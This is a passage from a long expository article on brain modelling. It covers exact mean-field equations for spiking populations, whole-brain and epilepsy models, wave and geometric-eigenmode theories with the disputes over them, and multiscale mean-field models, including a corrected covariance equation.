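$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2 + \bar\eta + Jr + I - \pi^2 r^2$$

with $v$ the average voltage. The second equation resembles the one for a single neuron, except that the term $-\pi^2 r^2$ replaces the reset. Each spike sends a neuron back to a very low voltage, so a high firing rate pulls the average down.

The uncoupled case is a good check. With $\Delta = 1$, $\bar\eta = 1$, $J = 0$ and $I = 0$, the first equation gives $v = -1/(2\pi r)$ at a steady state. Substituting that into the second equation and writing $u$ for $\pi^2 r^2$ gives $4u^2 - 4u - 1 = 0$. The positive solution is $u = (1+\sqrt{2})/2 \approx 1.207$, so $r \approx 0.350$ and $v \approx -0.455$.

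One can calculate the same rate without the population equations. A single quadratic neuron with a constant positive input $\eta$ fires at a rate of $\sqrt{\eta}/\pi$, and one with a negative input stays silent. Averaging these rates over the Lorentzian gives 0.350. This is higher than the rate of a neuron with the central input of 1, which is 0.318. A quarter of the population is silent, but the neurons with very strong inputs raise the average more than the silent ones lower it.

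### What "exact" means here

The equations hold exactly only under a long list of assumptions:

- Every neuron is a quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, with its spike peak at plus infinity and its reset at minus infinity.
- The constant inputs differ between neurons according to a Lorentzian distribution, and these differences never change.
- Every neuron connects to every other with the same strength.
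- The number of neurons is infinite.
- Synapses act instantly, and there is no random noise.

Time and voltage are also in rescaled units. If one unit of time stands for 10 milliseconds, a rate of 0.350 means 35 spikes per second.

No brain meets these conditions. Bossard and colleagues note that the equations are exact only for one particular infinite network, and that a neuron model with an exponential term instead of a squared one can better match how real neurons start a spike. But some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. Montbrió and colleagues found an excellent match between the equations and simulations of 10,000 neurons. When they replaced the Lorentzian inputs with Gaussian or uniform ones, the population behaved very similarly, and networks of identical neurons with independent noise agreed qualitatively.

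Montbrió and colleagues tested the two equations against a simulated population of neurons. With $J$ = 15, $\bar\eta$ = −5 and $\Delta$ = 1, the population has two stable states, with firing rates of about 0.08 and 1.03. They started it in the low state and applied a current of 3 for 30 units of time. The firing rate jumped, oscillated for a while as many neurons fired together, and settled at a high level. When they switched the current off, the population stayed in the high state. The equations reproduced the whole sequence, including the fading oscillations, which traditional rate equations fail to produce because they assume that neurons fire independently. The equations also correctly predicted that, in simulations, a rhythmic current would make the average rate chaotic at certain settings.

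With constant input, a single population of this kind always settles to a steady state. To get a lasting rhythm, a modeller has to add something, such as a second population or slower synapses. *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism to correctly describe fast oscillations in inhibitory networks* (2017) examines slower synapses and argues that the traditional equations lack this mechanism.

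### From one population to a whole brain

To model a whole brain, researchers give each region its own copy of the population equations and join the copies through a region-level connectome. With the exact equations, region $k$ receives the extra input

$$I_k(t) = G \sum_j W_{kj}\, r_j(t - \tau_{kj})$$

where $W_{kj}$ is the strength of the connection from region $j$, estimated from diffusion MRI, $\tau_{kj}$ is the time that signals take to arrive, and $G$ is a single number that scales all the connections together. The Virtual Brain, a software platform for whole-brain simulation, runs models of this type.

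Roberts, Gollo and colleagues built such a model with 513 regions in *Metastable brain waves* (2019). If the regions divided the cortex equally, each would stand for about 30 million neurons. The team used a population model based on membrane conductances, connected the excitatory populations, and gave every connection a 1-millisecond delay. The activity organised itself into waves that covered most of the cortex, starting from random states and with no noise. Some waves travelled across the cortex, some rotated, and others spread out from a point or converged on one. The median speed was 26 metres per second.

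The model stayed in each pattern for a median of 56 milliseconds before switching to another, while states in MEG recordings from resting people lasted a median of 48 milliseconds. The two distributions had a similar shape. This is encouraging, but the two durations were not defined in quite the same way. A switch in the model was a moment when coordination between the hemispheres broke down, while a switch in the MEG data was a change between twelve states that a statistical method had identified.

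The team also made the usual comparison with resting fMRI. They calculated how strongly the signals from each pair of regions rise and fall together, in both the scans and the model, and then correlated the two sets of numbers. The correlation was 0.30, or 0.41 after removing the signal common to the whole brain. A similar comparison with MEG gave 0.34. Earlier models of this kind had reached between about 0.1 and 0.5, usually with far fewer regions, and Roberts and colleagues had not adjusted their model's parameters to improve the match.

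A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only 17% of the variation between pairs. Some of the agreement probably comes from the connectome alone, since regions with strong direct connections tend to be active together both in the scans and in any model that passes activity along those connections. The correlation is also a poor way to distinguish between different kinds of dynamics. When the team tried other coupling strengths and delays, the best match came from a setting where waves coexisted with separate clusters of regions, but it was only marginally better than the match for smooth waves.

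The waves survived random rewiring of up to 15% of the connections, but at 20 to 25% the regions' activity became almost synchronous, and with more rewiring the waves disappeared. An artificial network in which connections weakened with distance also produced waves. It seems that the connectome contributes mainly by connecting nearby regions more strongly than distant ones, so wave theories that don't use a wiring diagram could still be right. Waves also appeared when the team replaced its regional model with Wilson–Cowan populations, or with simple oscillators that have only a phase. The prediction of waves is therefore robust across regional models, but researchers could not tell which model is right by observing waves in a brain.

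### The Virtual Brain in epilepsy

The most demanding test of these models is in surgery. When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons can remove or destroy the tissue where seizures begin. Avigdor, Ho and colleagues (2026) report in *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* that only about 50 to 70% of patients become free of seizures. A common reason for failure is that doctors have not found all the tissue responsible. Electrodes inside the skull record only where surgeons place them, and surgeons try to place as few as possible.

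The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a version of The Virtual Brain for this problem. Viktor Jirsa, who leads the project, describes it in MedicalExpo's *Neuroscience*. His team builds a model of the patient's brain from MRI and electrical recordings, which takes about 48 hours once the scans are done. Each region has an excitability value. A region with a high value starts seizures on its own, while one with a lower value joins in only if its neighbours drive it hard enough. The team looks for the values that best reproduce the patient's recorded seizures, and can then remove regions from the model to see whether the seizures stop. Jirsa says that understanding how a brain functions at this scale doesn't require copying every detail of it.

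Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* describes an early comparison of the model's findings with past operations. In patients who still had seizures after surgery, an average of about 41% of the model's positive findings counted as false, a larger share than in patients whose surgery had worked. Some of these "false" findings may have been seizure-producing tissue that the surgeons had left in place, in which case the model was right and the operation was incomplete. But the model may also do worse on difficult cases, where surgery tends to fail. A comparison with past operations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

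A clinical trial called EPINOV should be more informative. According to the registry entry in Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, it has 356 participants, randomly assigned to two groups. Clinicians receive the model's results when planning operations for one group but not the other. Everyone knows which group a patient is in, so expectations could affect decisions and the assessment of outcomes.

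The trial has not yet shown whether the model helps. At a meeting in 2025, the researchers presented two cases. In one, according to the model, removing less tissue could have been enough. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* gives late 2026 as the expected end of the evaluation phase, with data analysis to follow. A clear benefit would be strong evidence that regional averages are detailed enough for at least one medical decision. It would not show that a neuron-level model would do worse, because the trial does not include one.

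### Easy to analyse, harder to interpret

Population models are cheap to run, but their small size also makes them easier to understand. With two equations per region, a model of 513 regions has 1,026 variables. For a single population one can often find every possible behaviour with pencil and paper. In the exact equations, the boundary of the region with two stable states is

$$\bar\eta = -\pi^2 r^2 - \frac{3\Delta^2}{4\pi^2 r^2}, \qquad J = 2\pi^2 r + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\pi^2 r^3}$$

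According to these formulas, when $J$ = 15 and $\Delta$ = 1, both states exist for $\bar\eta$ between about −5.7 and −3.1. This explains why a temporary current of 3 switched the population on in the simulation. The current raised the effective input from −5 to −2, where the low state does not exist. The low state existed again once the current was removed, but the population remained in the high state. Finding these limits with only a spiking simulation would have required many runs.

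Because population models are simpler, they are also easier to fit. Roberts and colleagues could run their model over a grid of coupling strengths and delays, and the epilepsy team can fit a separate model to each patient. But the fit may not be unique, because different excitability values may reproduce the same seizure, particularly if no electrode was near its source. Researchers have created artificial patients for whom the correct answer is known, so that they can measure how often an estimation method is wrong. EBRAINS's *Thirty New Personalised ‘Virtual Brain Twins’ Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research* describes a public set of thirty.

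Fitted parameters can also be hard to interpret. Wilson and Cowan derived their S-shaped curve in two ways, first by assuming that cells differ in their thresholds and then by assuming that they differ in how many synapses they have. Both lead to the same equation, so a biologist cannot infer from a measured steepness $a$ which of the two varies. The connection strengths $c_1$ to $c_4$ nominally stand for the average number of synapses per cell, but their values in the examples range from 2 to 22, while a real cortical neuron has thousands of synapses.

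The global coupling $G$ corresponds even less closely to anything in the tissue. Diffusion MRI gives connection strengths in arbitrary units, so $G$ partly converts those units into an effect on neurons and partly compensates for whatever the regional equations leave out. In the exact equations, $J$ and $\Delta$ correspond only to properties of the model's idealised neurons.

This matters most for predicting the effects of drugs. Suppose a sedative makes inhibitory currents last twice as long. In the Wilson–Cowan equations, that might mean a larger $c_2$, a larger $c_4$, a longer time constant or some mixture of these, and the equations don't determine which. Bossard and colleagues conclude that interpreting such a model in terms of receptors requires additional assumptions, so they prefer population models that keep some receptor properties explicit.

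## The case for waves and cortical shape

Population models of the whole brain still need a region-level connectome. Some researchers think even this is too much detail. They hold that large-scale activity consists of waves, and that the physics and shape of the tissue determine which waves are possible. In Monash Lens (2023), the neuroscientist Alex Fornito compares the brain to a pond whose shape influences the ripples from a falling pebble. On this view, researchers can predict EEG or fMRI recordings without tracking individual neurons.

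### Waves in a conducting material

Vitaly Galinsky and Lawrence Frank, of the University of California, San Diego, have the most radical theory of this kind. In *Critically synchronized brain waves form an effective, robust and flexible basis* (2023), they object that modellers have to add the LIF neuron's spikes by hand. They also cite experiments in which a neuron's response depended on the direction a signal came from, which a single voltage cannot represent. Both criticisms of the LIF neuron are fair, but they apply less to Hodgkin–Huxley and compartmental models.

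Their own theory begins by ignoring cells. It treats brain tissue as a continuous material with average electrical properties at each point. Charge can't appear or vanish, so the charge at a point changes only when current flows in or out. Combining this with Ohm's law gives an equation for the voltage $\Psi$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla^2\Psi = -\nabla\cdot(\Sigma\,\nabla\Psi)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the tissue's conductivity divided by its permittivity (a measure of how the tissue responds to an electric field). Nerve fibres conduct much better lengthwise than crosswise, so $\Sigma$ depends on direction (anisotropy). It also varies from place to place (inhomogeneity).

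The next step is to try a simple wave as a solution. Its wave vector $k$ points in the direction of travel and gets longer as the wavelength gets shorter. The equation then fixes how fast the wave fades, $\gamma$, and how fast it oscillates, $\omega$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\Sigma_{ij}k_ik_j}{k^2}, \qquad \omega = -\frac{(\partial_i\Sigma_{ij})\,k_j}{k^2}$$

with repeated indices summed over the three directions of space. The first formula is just the conductivity in the direction of travel. A wave that runs along the fibres therefore dies quickly, while one that crosses them lasts longer. The second formula depends on how the conductivity changes from place to place. In uniform tissue it is zero, and the voltage fades without oscillating at all. The theory needs anisotropy to keep the damping weak and inhomogeneity to have a wave in the first place.

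It also predicts that doubling a wave's length doubles its frequency, whereas longer waves on a violin string have lower frequencies. The damping does not depend on wavelength, so a wave twice as long completes twice as many cycles before it fades.

Galinsky and Frank applied these formulas to the cortex in *Emergence of localized persistent weakly-evanescent cortical brain wave loops* (2019), using tissue properties estimated from MRI. ("Weakly evanescent" means slow to fade.) The longest-lasting waves travel within the thin layers of the cortex, at right angles both to the average fibre direction and to the direction in which the tissue changes. Because the cortex is folded, such a path can close into a loop, and the wave then circulates around it. Galinsky and Frank report that their results are consistent with studies of travelling waves in the brain and with the peak frequencies of EEG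 signals.

This is a weak test, because population models also produce travelling waves and rhythms. Nor can the theory predict how strong the waves are, because if a wave solves the equation, the same wave at twice the height does too.

The equation has no source of energy either. Conductivity is always positive, so every wave in this first version fades eventually. A later version, in Galinsky and Frank (2023), *Critical brain wave dynamics of neuronal avalanches*, lets waves interact and gain energy. In this version $\gamma$ can be a growth rate, and as it approaches a critical value $\gamma_c$, the time between peaks becomes

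$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\omega\sqrt{1-\gamma^2/\gamma_c^2}}$$

At 90% of the critical value, the period is 2.3 times that of the original wave, and at 99% it is 7.1 times. The wave also changes from a smooth oscillation to brief spikes separated by long pauses, so the same equation produces both rhythms and something like the firing of neurons.

Galinsky and Frank tested this version on neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity in slices of cortex. Small avalanches are common and large ones rare, and their sizes and durations follow a power law, so they have no typical scale. The theory's curves closely match the measured ones, including a small bump near the end of the power law. But Galinsky and Frank point out that several mechanisms can produce similar statistics, so the match doesn't show that waves cause avalanches.

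The growth rate is the weak point in the claim that cellular detail is unnecessary. In living tissue, the energy for a growing wave has to come from ion channels, pumps and synapses. The theory sums up their effect in a few free parameters. Population models make the same simplification, and both approaches therefore have difficulty predicting what a drug will do.

Galinsky and Frank also built learning algorithms inspired by their waves, and report that the algorithms beat deep neural networks on standard test datasets. This result is evidence that such waves could perform computations, but not that the brain uses them that way.

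### What a vibrating string shows

A second group of wave theories starts from the shape of the cortex and uses eigenmodes, the patterns in which a system naturally vibrates. A violin string of length $L$, fixed at both ends, is the simplest case. Its modes are the curves $\psi$ that satisfy

$$\frac{d^2\psi}{dx^2} = -\lambda\psi$$

and vanish at the ends. They are the sine waves $\sin(n\pi x/L)$, with one arch, two arches, three arches and so on. The string can take any shape, but every shape is a sum of these modes in some proportion.

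Suppose a player pulls the middle of the string one millimetre to the side, so that it forms a triangle. The triangle contains 0.81 millimetres of the first mode, none of the second, 0.09 of the third and 0.03 of the fifth. The first mode alone accounts for 98.6% of the shape, measured by squared displacement, so a few modes are enough to approximate a simple shape like this one.

A real string's modes also explain its sound, because each one vibrates at its own frequency. But the same sine waves would describe the shape of a thread laid on a table in the same triangle just as accurately, even though the thread isn't vibrating.

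Selen Atasoy and colleagues applied this mathematics to the connectome in 2016. They represented the cortex of each of ten people as a dense mesh of points, and connected each point to its neighbours on the surface and, through nerve fibres traced with diffusion MRI, to some distant points. They replaced the second derivative with the graph Laplacian, which compares the value at each point with the values at the points connected to it. The resulting modes are called connectome harmonics.

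Atasoy and colleagues compared the harmonics with seven networks of regions that are active together when people rest. In all ten people, one of these, the default mode network, resembled a harmonic ranked around ninth from longest wavelength to shortest. The resemblance weakened significantly when the team randomised the long-range fibres and kept the local connections. The match for the other six networks varied more from person to person.

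They also put the connectome into a neural field model based on the Wilson–Cowan equations, a population model in which activity varies continuously across the cortex. The model spontaneously produced oscillating patterns built from the harmonics. When they weakened excitation or strengthened inhibition, the oscillations slowed, much as brain oscillations do when people lose consciousness.

### Cortical shape against the connectome

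In the best-known study in this field, *Geometric constraints on human brain function* (2023), Pang, Aquino and colleagues examined whether the connectome is needed at all. They calculated modes from the cortical surface alone, using the equation for the string with the second derivative replaced by the Laplace–Beltrami operator, its counterpart for curved surfaces.

The idea comes from a neural field model in which activity $\phi$ spreads as a damped wave:

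$$\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_s^2}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial t^2}+\frac{2}{\gamma_s}\frac{\partial}{\partial t}+1-r_s^2\nabla^2\right]\phi = Q$$

$Q$ is the input, $\gamma_s$ the damping rate, and $r_s$ the distance connections typically reach. On a surface with modes $\psi_j$, this equation splits into a separate one for each mode. A steady input excites mode $j$ in proportion to $1/(1+r_s^2\lambda_j)$, which is smaller for shorter wavelengths. If $r_s$ were 30 millimetres, a mode with a wavelength of 120 millimetres would respond about 12 times as strongly as one with a wavelength of 30 millimetres. The model therefore predicts that broad patterns dominate.

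Pang and colleagues used fMRI data from 255 healthy people in the Human Connectome Project. The data included scans at rest and 47 maps per person comparing brain activity between conditions in seven tasks. They rebuilt each map from up to 200 modes and measured accuracy as the correlation between the original and the reconstruction. Ten modes gave a correlation of at least 0.38, and about 100 gave 0.80. The first 100 modes all have wavelengths longer than about 40 millimetres.

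Removing the 50 modes with the longest wavelengths lowered accuracy for task maps by 40 to 60%, compared with only 2 to 4% for the 50 shortest. Long wavelengths also dominated another 10,000 maps from 1,178 experiments. These results depend partly on the method, because the team first averaged the data within 180 regions per hemisphere, which removes fine detail. With smaller regions, they needed more modes to reach the same accuracy.

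Pang and colleagues then compared three kinds of modes. The geometric modes did best, followed closely by the modes of an artificial network in which the chance of a connection falls exponentially with distance. The modes of a measured connectome did worst. The team took this as support for neural field theory's prediction that the brain's shape constrains its activity more fundamentally than the connectome does.

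They also used the wave equation to model the resting brain, and compared it with a neural mass model whose regions were linked by a connectome.

| | Wave model | Neural mass model |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling between pairs of regions (correlation with data) | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Average coupling of each region (correlation with data) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Changes in coupling over time (distance from data, lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.19 |
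| Fixed parameters | 1 | 15 |
| Fitted parameters | 1 | 4 |

On the first measure the two models perform equally, and neither does very well. The best argument for the wave model is that it matches the other while being much simpler. It also responded to a one-millisecond pulse to the primary visual cortex with a wave that split along the two main pathways of visual processing, although nobody had built this into the model. Neuroscientists usually explain these pathways by specific connections. Visual areas higher in the processing hierarchy also reached their peak later, as they do in real brains.

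### The dispute over the geometric modes

The first detailed criticism came within two months. In *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023) argued that if the shape of the cortex explains brain activity, its modes should fit real activity better than scrambled activity. They projected seven task maps onto a sphere, rotated them at random 5,000 times and put them back on the cortex in the wrong places. The geometric modes fitted the rotated maps about as well as the real ones. Modes of a sphere and of 100 randomly generated bulbous shapes also fitted the real maps about as well as modes of the cortex did.

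In *Reply to: Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Pang and colleagues (2023) argued that rotation is the wrong test. The modes of a sphere come in groups with the same wavelength, and rotating a map only moves activity between modes in the same group. The total in each group hardly changes, so neither does the accuracy. When they used maps scrambled in a way that kept the local smoothness but destroyed the overall layout, the geometric modes fitted the real maps better than the scrambled ones. As for the sphere, they said that the cortex is roughly spherical at the scale of fMRI. Modes of shapes with legs and spikes (an armadillo, a horse and a dragon) did worse.

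Pang and colleagues seem to be right about the rotation test. They concede more in their answer about the sphere, since it means that the folds of the cortex contribute little to the result. The result depends mostly on the fact that nearby points on a large rounded surface tend to be active together. They compare the case to a drum and a pancake, which have similar modes even though only the drum makes a sound, and rightly argue that the drum's shape still constrains its vibrations. But we can't tell from the good fit whether the cortex is more like the drum or the pancake. We need the wave model and tests of its dynamics to settle that.

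A second criticism concerned how the connectome was built. Software that traces nerve fibres from diffusion MRI tends to end too many of them on the ridges of the cortex and too few in the grooves, and Pang and colleagues had recorded each connection only as present or absent. In *Eigenmodes of the brain*, Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024) mapped new connectomes for the same people, reduced the bias towards ridges and kept the strengths of the connections. They summarised accuracy over all numbers of modes up to 200 as a single percentage.

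| Source of the modes | Rest | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome used by Pang and colleagues | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Connectome mapped by Mansour L. and colleagues | 74.8% | 84.0% |
| Cortical shape | 75.5% | 83.1% |

Shape's advantage nearly disappeared for brain activity at rest and slightly reversed for activity during tasks. Mansour L. and colleagues consider the remaining differences too small to show which approach is better. These results undermine the claim that shape is the more fundamental constraint, although shape is still much easier to measure.

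Explanations based on cortical shape and on the connectome may be compatible. The wave equation already assumes that connections weaken with distance, and real connectomes largely follow that rule. In *Geometric constraints on the architecture of mammalian cortical connectomes*, a neural field model favouring connections that help excite the geometric modes reproduces features of the connectomes of five mammal species. If wiring develops this way, a good connectome and a good surface mesh will contain much of the same information.

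The remaining question is about the rare long connections that the distance rule doesn't predict. Vohryzek, Sanz-Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond cortical geometry*, added them to a network that otherwise followed the rule. A summary from the Catalan research institution ICREA (2025) shows that this network's modes reconstructed an example map from a motor task more efficiently than the geometric modes did when 20 or fewer modes were used. Maran, Muller and Fulcher (2025), in *Context-dependent influences of local and non-local connectivity on macroscale cortical activity*, conclude that the importance of long connections depends on the context. Their conclusion is notable because Fulcher also co-authored the study by Pang and colleagues. Pang has also worked with Mansour L. on *On Reconstruction of Cortical Functional Maps Using Subject-Specific Geometric and Connectome Eigenmodes*,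 which uses each person's own brain structure instead of a group average.

Surgery provides a more direct test than any of these comparisons. Cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, leaves the shape of the cortex intact, so shape alone would predict no change in brain activity. Faskowitz and colleagues point out that activity quickly changes. Pang and colleagues reply that their approach can accommodate such findings because it includes connections that weaken with distance, but this works only if the modeller removes the severed connections from the model.

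### Do waves control anything?

Freeman, who proposed a theory of neural masses, thought EEG waves were a side effect of collective activity, but Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT, thinks the brain uses them.

According to the Picower Institute, where Miller works, synapses store memories and goals but change too slowly to control thought from one moment to the next. Many neurons also take part in several networks, so something must select which network is active. Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy propose that relatively slow alpha and beta waves make this selection. In their proposal, these waves travel across the cortex like moving stencils and determine where faster gamma waves can process sensory information. Where waves meet, they add or cancel, which could itself be a form of computation.

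There is good evidence that waves accompany mental activity. Scientific American's *"Traveling" Brain Waves May Be Critical for Cognition* reports an experiment in which waves began to move mostly in the same direction when people tried to recall something. People performed better when the direction was more consistent. Technology Networks' *Rotating brain waves help thoughts circle back after distraction* describes recordings from Miller's laboratory. After a distraction, the pattern of activity across neurons rotated in an abstract mathematical space, and a real wave rotated across the cortex at the same speed.

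Neither finding shows that the waves cause anything. Neurons working together on a task might produce a wave as a by-product, just as an engine hums louder when it works harder.

Miller has two lines of evidence that come closer to showing that waves have a causal role. First, his laboratory found signs that a wave's electric field can influence when neurons fire without acting through synapses, an effect called ephaptic coupling. This would give waves a way to act on neurons, but it does not show that recall or attention depends on it. Second, three anaesthetics that act on different molecules all cause unconsciousness and disrupt waves in a similar way. This suggests that large-scale organisation matters more than any particular receptor. But the drugs also change how neurons fire and communicate, which could cause both the disrupted waves and the unconsciousness.

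A better experiment would alter the direction or timing of a wave without changing average firing rates, then check whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Miller acknowledges that direct evidence of computation by waves is still to come. Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026) presents a review that also suggests a computational role, in building internal representations of the outside world. According to The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*, scientists first observed travelling waves a century ago, "but we know little about what they do".

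The Transmitter reports that only a few per cent of cortical neurons fire as a wave passes. The same wave could therefore cross a patch of cortex many times and activate different cells each time. If the content of a thought depends on which cells fire, a theory of waves will not capture it. The existence of waves also does not favour wave theories over their rivals, since coupled population models and a neuron-level model of the mouse cortex produce waves too.

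### A new backbone for neuroscience?

Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute made the boldest claim for this approach in 2018, predicting that connectome harmonics would become the backbone of our understanding of brain and mind. Johnson also urged neuroscientists, psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers to drop what they were doing and learn about them. Johnson later called that appeal hyperbole but stood by the direction.

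The argument was that scientists know a lot about neurons and about behaviour, but have few simple ideas that connect the two. Harmonics might provide one, because researchers can calculate them from a brain scan and measure how strongly each is active. Johnson suggested that mental illnesses might leave recognisable patterns in the harmonics, that intelligence might be the ability to switch cleanly between complex patterns, and that experiences might be pleasant when the active harmonics are in consonance, like the notes of a chord.

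Readers raised several objections. Neuroscientists already understand the early stages of vision fairly well, and harmonics add little to their explanation. Injuries and electrical stimulation show that many functions depend on particular places in the brain, which would be unexpected if whole-brain patterns produced those functions. And a harmonious pattern of activity need not represent a pleasant feeling, just as a description of an orange need not be written in orange ink.

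The general point behind these objections is that enough modes can describe any pattern of activity, whatever produced it. A sound engineer can break recordings of a lecture and a sonata into the same set of sine waves without learning what the lecturer said. *Beyond networks* observes that researchers usually treat eigenmodes as templates for compressing data and overlook their physical meaning as resonances. Treating them as resonances would yield predictions about how the brain responds to a disturbance, but it would not explain what the response is for.

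Researchers at Johnson's institute remain interested in the idea. Volpato (2023), in *On Connectome and Geometric Eigenmodes of Brain Activity*, considers both kinds of mode promising, but says it is still unclear how to measure the brain dynamics that matter directly for experience. Johnson's proposal about mental illness is the easiest to test. If harmonics were better than simpler measures from the same scans at predicting which patients would respond to a drug, psychiatrists would have a reason to learn about them.

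## The case for combining scales

The effects of drugs are hard to model with any of the approaches so far. A drug acts on receptors, the proteins through which a neuron detects chemical signals, while EEG and fMRI show activity summed over huge numbers of cells. Wave theories leave receptors out, and in most population models it is unclear which parameter a drug should change. A model of every neuron could include the receptors, but it would be enormous, and most of its detail would be irrelevant to the drug.

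The middle position is to keep the microscopic mechanisms needed to answer a question and average over the rest. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (Destexhe, 2026) defends this approach for studying drugs and brain diseases. Bossard and colleagues, including Destexhe, trace one chain of such models from a single neuron to the whole cortex and examine the assumptions made at each step.

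### From synapses to a firing rate

The chain begins with a transfer function, which gives a neuron's average firing rate for given rates of excitatory and inhibitory input spikes. It plays the same role as the S-shaped curve in the Wilson–Cowan equations, but modellers calculate most of it from the properties of cells and synapses.

In the LIF neuron, input currents simply add up. A real synapse opens channels in the membrane, so the current also depends on the cell's voltage. The average conductance of the excitatory ($s = e$) or inhibitory ($s = i$) synapses on a cell is

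$$G_s = \nu_s K_s \tau_s Q_s$$

where $\nu_s$ is the firing rate of the cells sending the spikes, $K_s$ the number of synapses, $Q_s$ the conductance that one spike adds, and $\tau_s$ the time it takes to decay. Each kind of channel pulls the cell towards its own voltage, and the average voltage is a compromise:

$$\mu_V = \frac{G_e E_e + G_i E_i + g_L E_L - W}{G_e + G_i + g_L}$$

Excitatory channels pull the membrane voltage towards $E_e$ = 0 millivolts, inhibitory channels towards $E_i$ = −80 millivolts, and the membrane's leak, with conductance $g_L$, towards $E_L$ ≈ −64 millivolts. $W$ is an adaptation current, which becomes relevant later.

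Because spikes arrive irregularly, the voltage also fluctuates. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_V$ and typically last for a time $\tau_V$, the firing rate is roughly the share of time the voltage spends above the threshold, divided by $\tau_V$:

$$F = \frac{1}{2\tau_V}\,\text{erfc}\left(\frac{V_{\text{thr}} - \mu_V}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_V}\right)$$

Half of erfc is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond a given point. Suppose the average voltage is 8 millivolts below the threshold, with fluctuations of 4 millivolts that last 10 milliseconds. The neuron then fires about 2.3 times a second, whereas an LIF neuron with a steady input of the same average would not fire. If the average voltage falls another 3 millivolts, the rate drops to 0.3 times a second.

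A drug can cause a shift of that size. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated circuit in which each cell has about 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory synapses. With the paper's values, if excitatory cells fire twice a second and inhibitory cells five times, lengthening the inhibitory decay time from 5 to 7 milliseconds lowers the average voltage by about 3 millivolts. The modeller changes a property of the synapse and uses the equations to calculate the effect on firing.

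Modellers have to fit the threshold. Real neurons have no fixed threshold, so $V_{\text{thr}}$ varies with the average voltage and with the size and speed of the fluctuations. Bossard and colleagues report that in tests on several model neurons, a constant threshold gave a goodness of fit of 84.6%, while one with four fitted parameters gave 99.0%. The formula also described recordings from 30 pyramidal cells in mouse visual cortex, although the cells differed considerably from one another.

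This step keeps the conductances and decay times but discards how the voltage changes over time and when individual spikes occur. It is reliable only if a neuron has many weak, nearly independent inputs that change slowly compared with how fast the neuron responds.

### From one neuron to a population

A master equation describes how the probability of each possible state of a system changes over time. Here the state is a population's activity, which is the share of its neurons that fire in a short time bin, divided by the bin's length, $T$. Given the current activity, each neuron fires in the next bin with probability $TF$, independently of the others. The number of spikes then varies like the number of heads in many tosses of a biased coin.

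For example, if 8,000 neurons each fire five times a second and a bin lasts 20 milliseconds, each neuron has a 10% chance of firing in a bin. The average is 800 spikes per bin, with a standard deviation of 27.

This step assumes that all neurons in a population are alike, that none fires twice in one bin, and that activity in each bin depends only on activity in the previous one. It keeps the size of the population but discards which neuron connects to which. Bossard and colleagues consider the assumptions most plausible when neurons fire irregularly and with little correlation, as in the awake cortex, but strong synchrony can invalidate them.

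Calculating the probability of every state would still be too much work. Modellers therefore follow only the average rate $\nu$ of each population and the covariances $c$, which measure how much the rates fluctuate and how far they do so together. For population $\mu$,

$$T\frac{d\nu_\mu}{dt} = F_\mu - \nu_\mu + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\lambda,\eta} \frac{\partial^2 F_\mu}{\partial\nu_\lambda\,\partial\nu_\eta}\, c_{\lambda\eta}$$

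The rate moves towards the value that the transfer function gives. The last term corrects for fluctuations. Where the transfer function curves upwards, a chance rise in activity increases firing more than an equal fall decreases it. The equation does not account for skew in the distribution of activity, so it works best when fluctuations are small.

### An error in the covariance equation

The covariances need their own equation. Sami El Boustani and Destexhe published one in 2009, and later models reused it, but Bossard and colleagues found a mistake when they derived it again.

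A single population near a steady state is enough to show it. Let $a$ be the variance that random firing adds in one bin, and let $J$ be the change in the population's output when its own activity rises by one unit. The two versions are

$$\text{published:}\quad T\frac{dc}{dt} = a - 2(1-J)\,c$$

$$\text{corrected:}\quad T\frac{dc}{dt} = a - (1-J^2)\,c$$

The variance depends on the average squared jump in activity from one bin to the next. The original derivation calculated the squared jump at the average activity instead of averaging it over all the activity levels the population visits. This left out a term, $(1-J)^2c$, that is as important as the ones it kept.

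When $J$ = 0, the population's past has no effect on its future, so each bin is an independent draw and the variance must be $a$. The corrected equation gives $a$, but the published one gives half that. With strong inhibitory feedback ($J$ = −0.9), the correct variance is 20 times the published one. Below $J$ = −1, the equation for the average still looks stable, but the fluctuations grow, and the published variance equation doesn't show this.

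The mistake affects the original theory and two later models of local circuits, from 2018 and 2019, wherever they predict the size of fluctuations. Their published comparisons with spiking networks therefore did not test the correct equation. Bossard and colleagues checked the correction against exact solutions of the master equation but not against spiking networks, so it may or may not fit those better. The correction doesn't alter the form of the equation for the average rate, but it can change the rate by changing the covariance in the last term.

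Models that follow only average rates are unaffected. These include the whole-brain model of Sacha and colleagues, although their paper contains the old covariance equation, as does Destexhe's article of August 2026.

### Adaptation and the whole cortex

A transfer function's output depends only on its current input. *A mean-field model for conductance-based networks* (Zerlaut and Destexhe, 2017) reported that its averaged equations accurately predicted how a simulated spiking network responds to changing input. But Bossard and colleagues point out that the version published in 2018 did not reproduce the long dip in voltage after a strong stimulus or the network's tendency to resonate at about 50 cycles a second.

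The dip comes from spike-frequency adaptation. Each spike adds to a slow current that makes further spikes less likely. Matteo di Volo and colleagues therefore added the population's average adaptation current, $W$, in 2019. In the whole-brain model it follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_w} + b\,\nu_e$$

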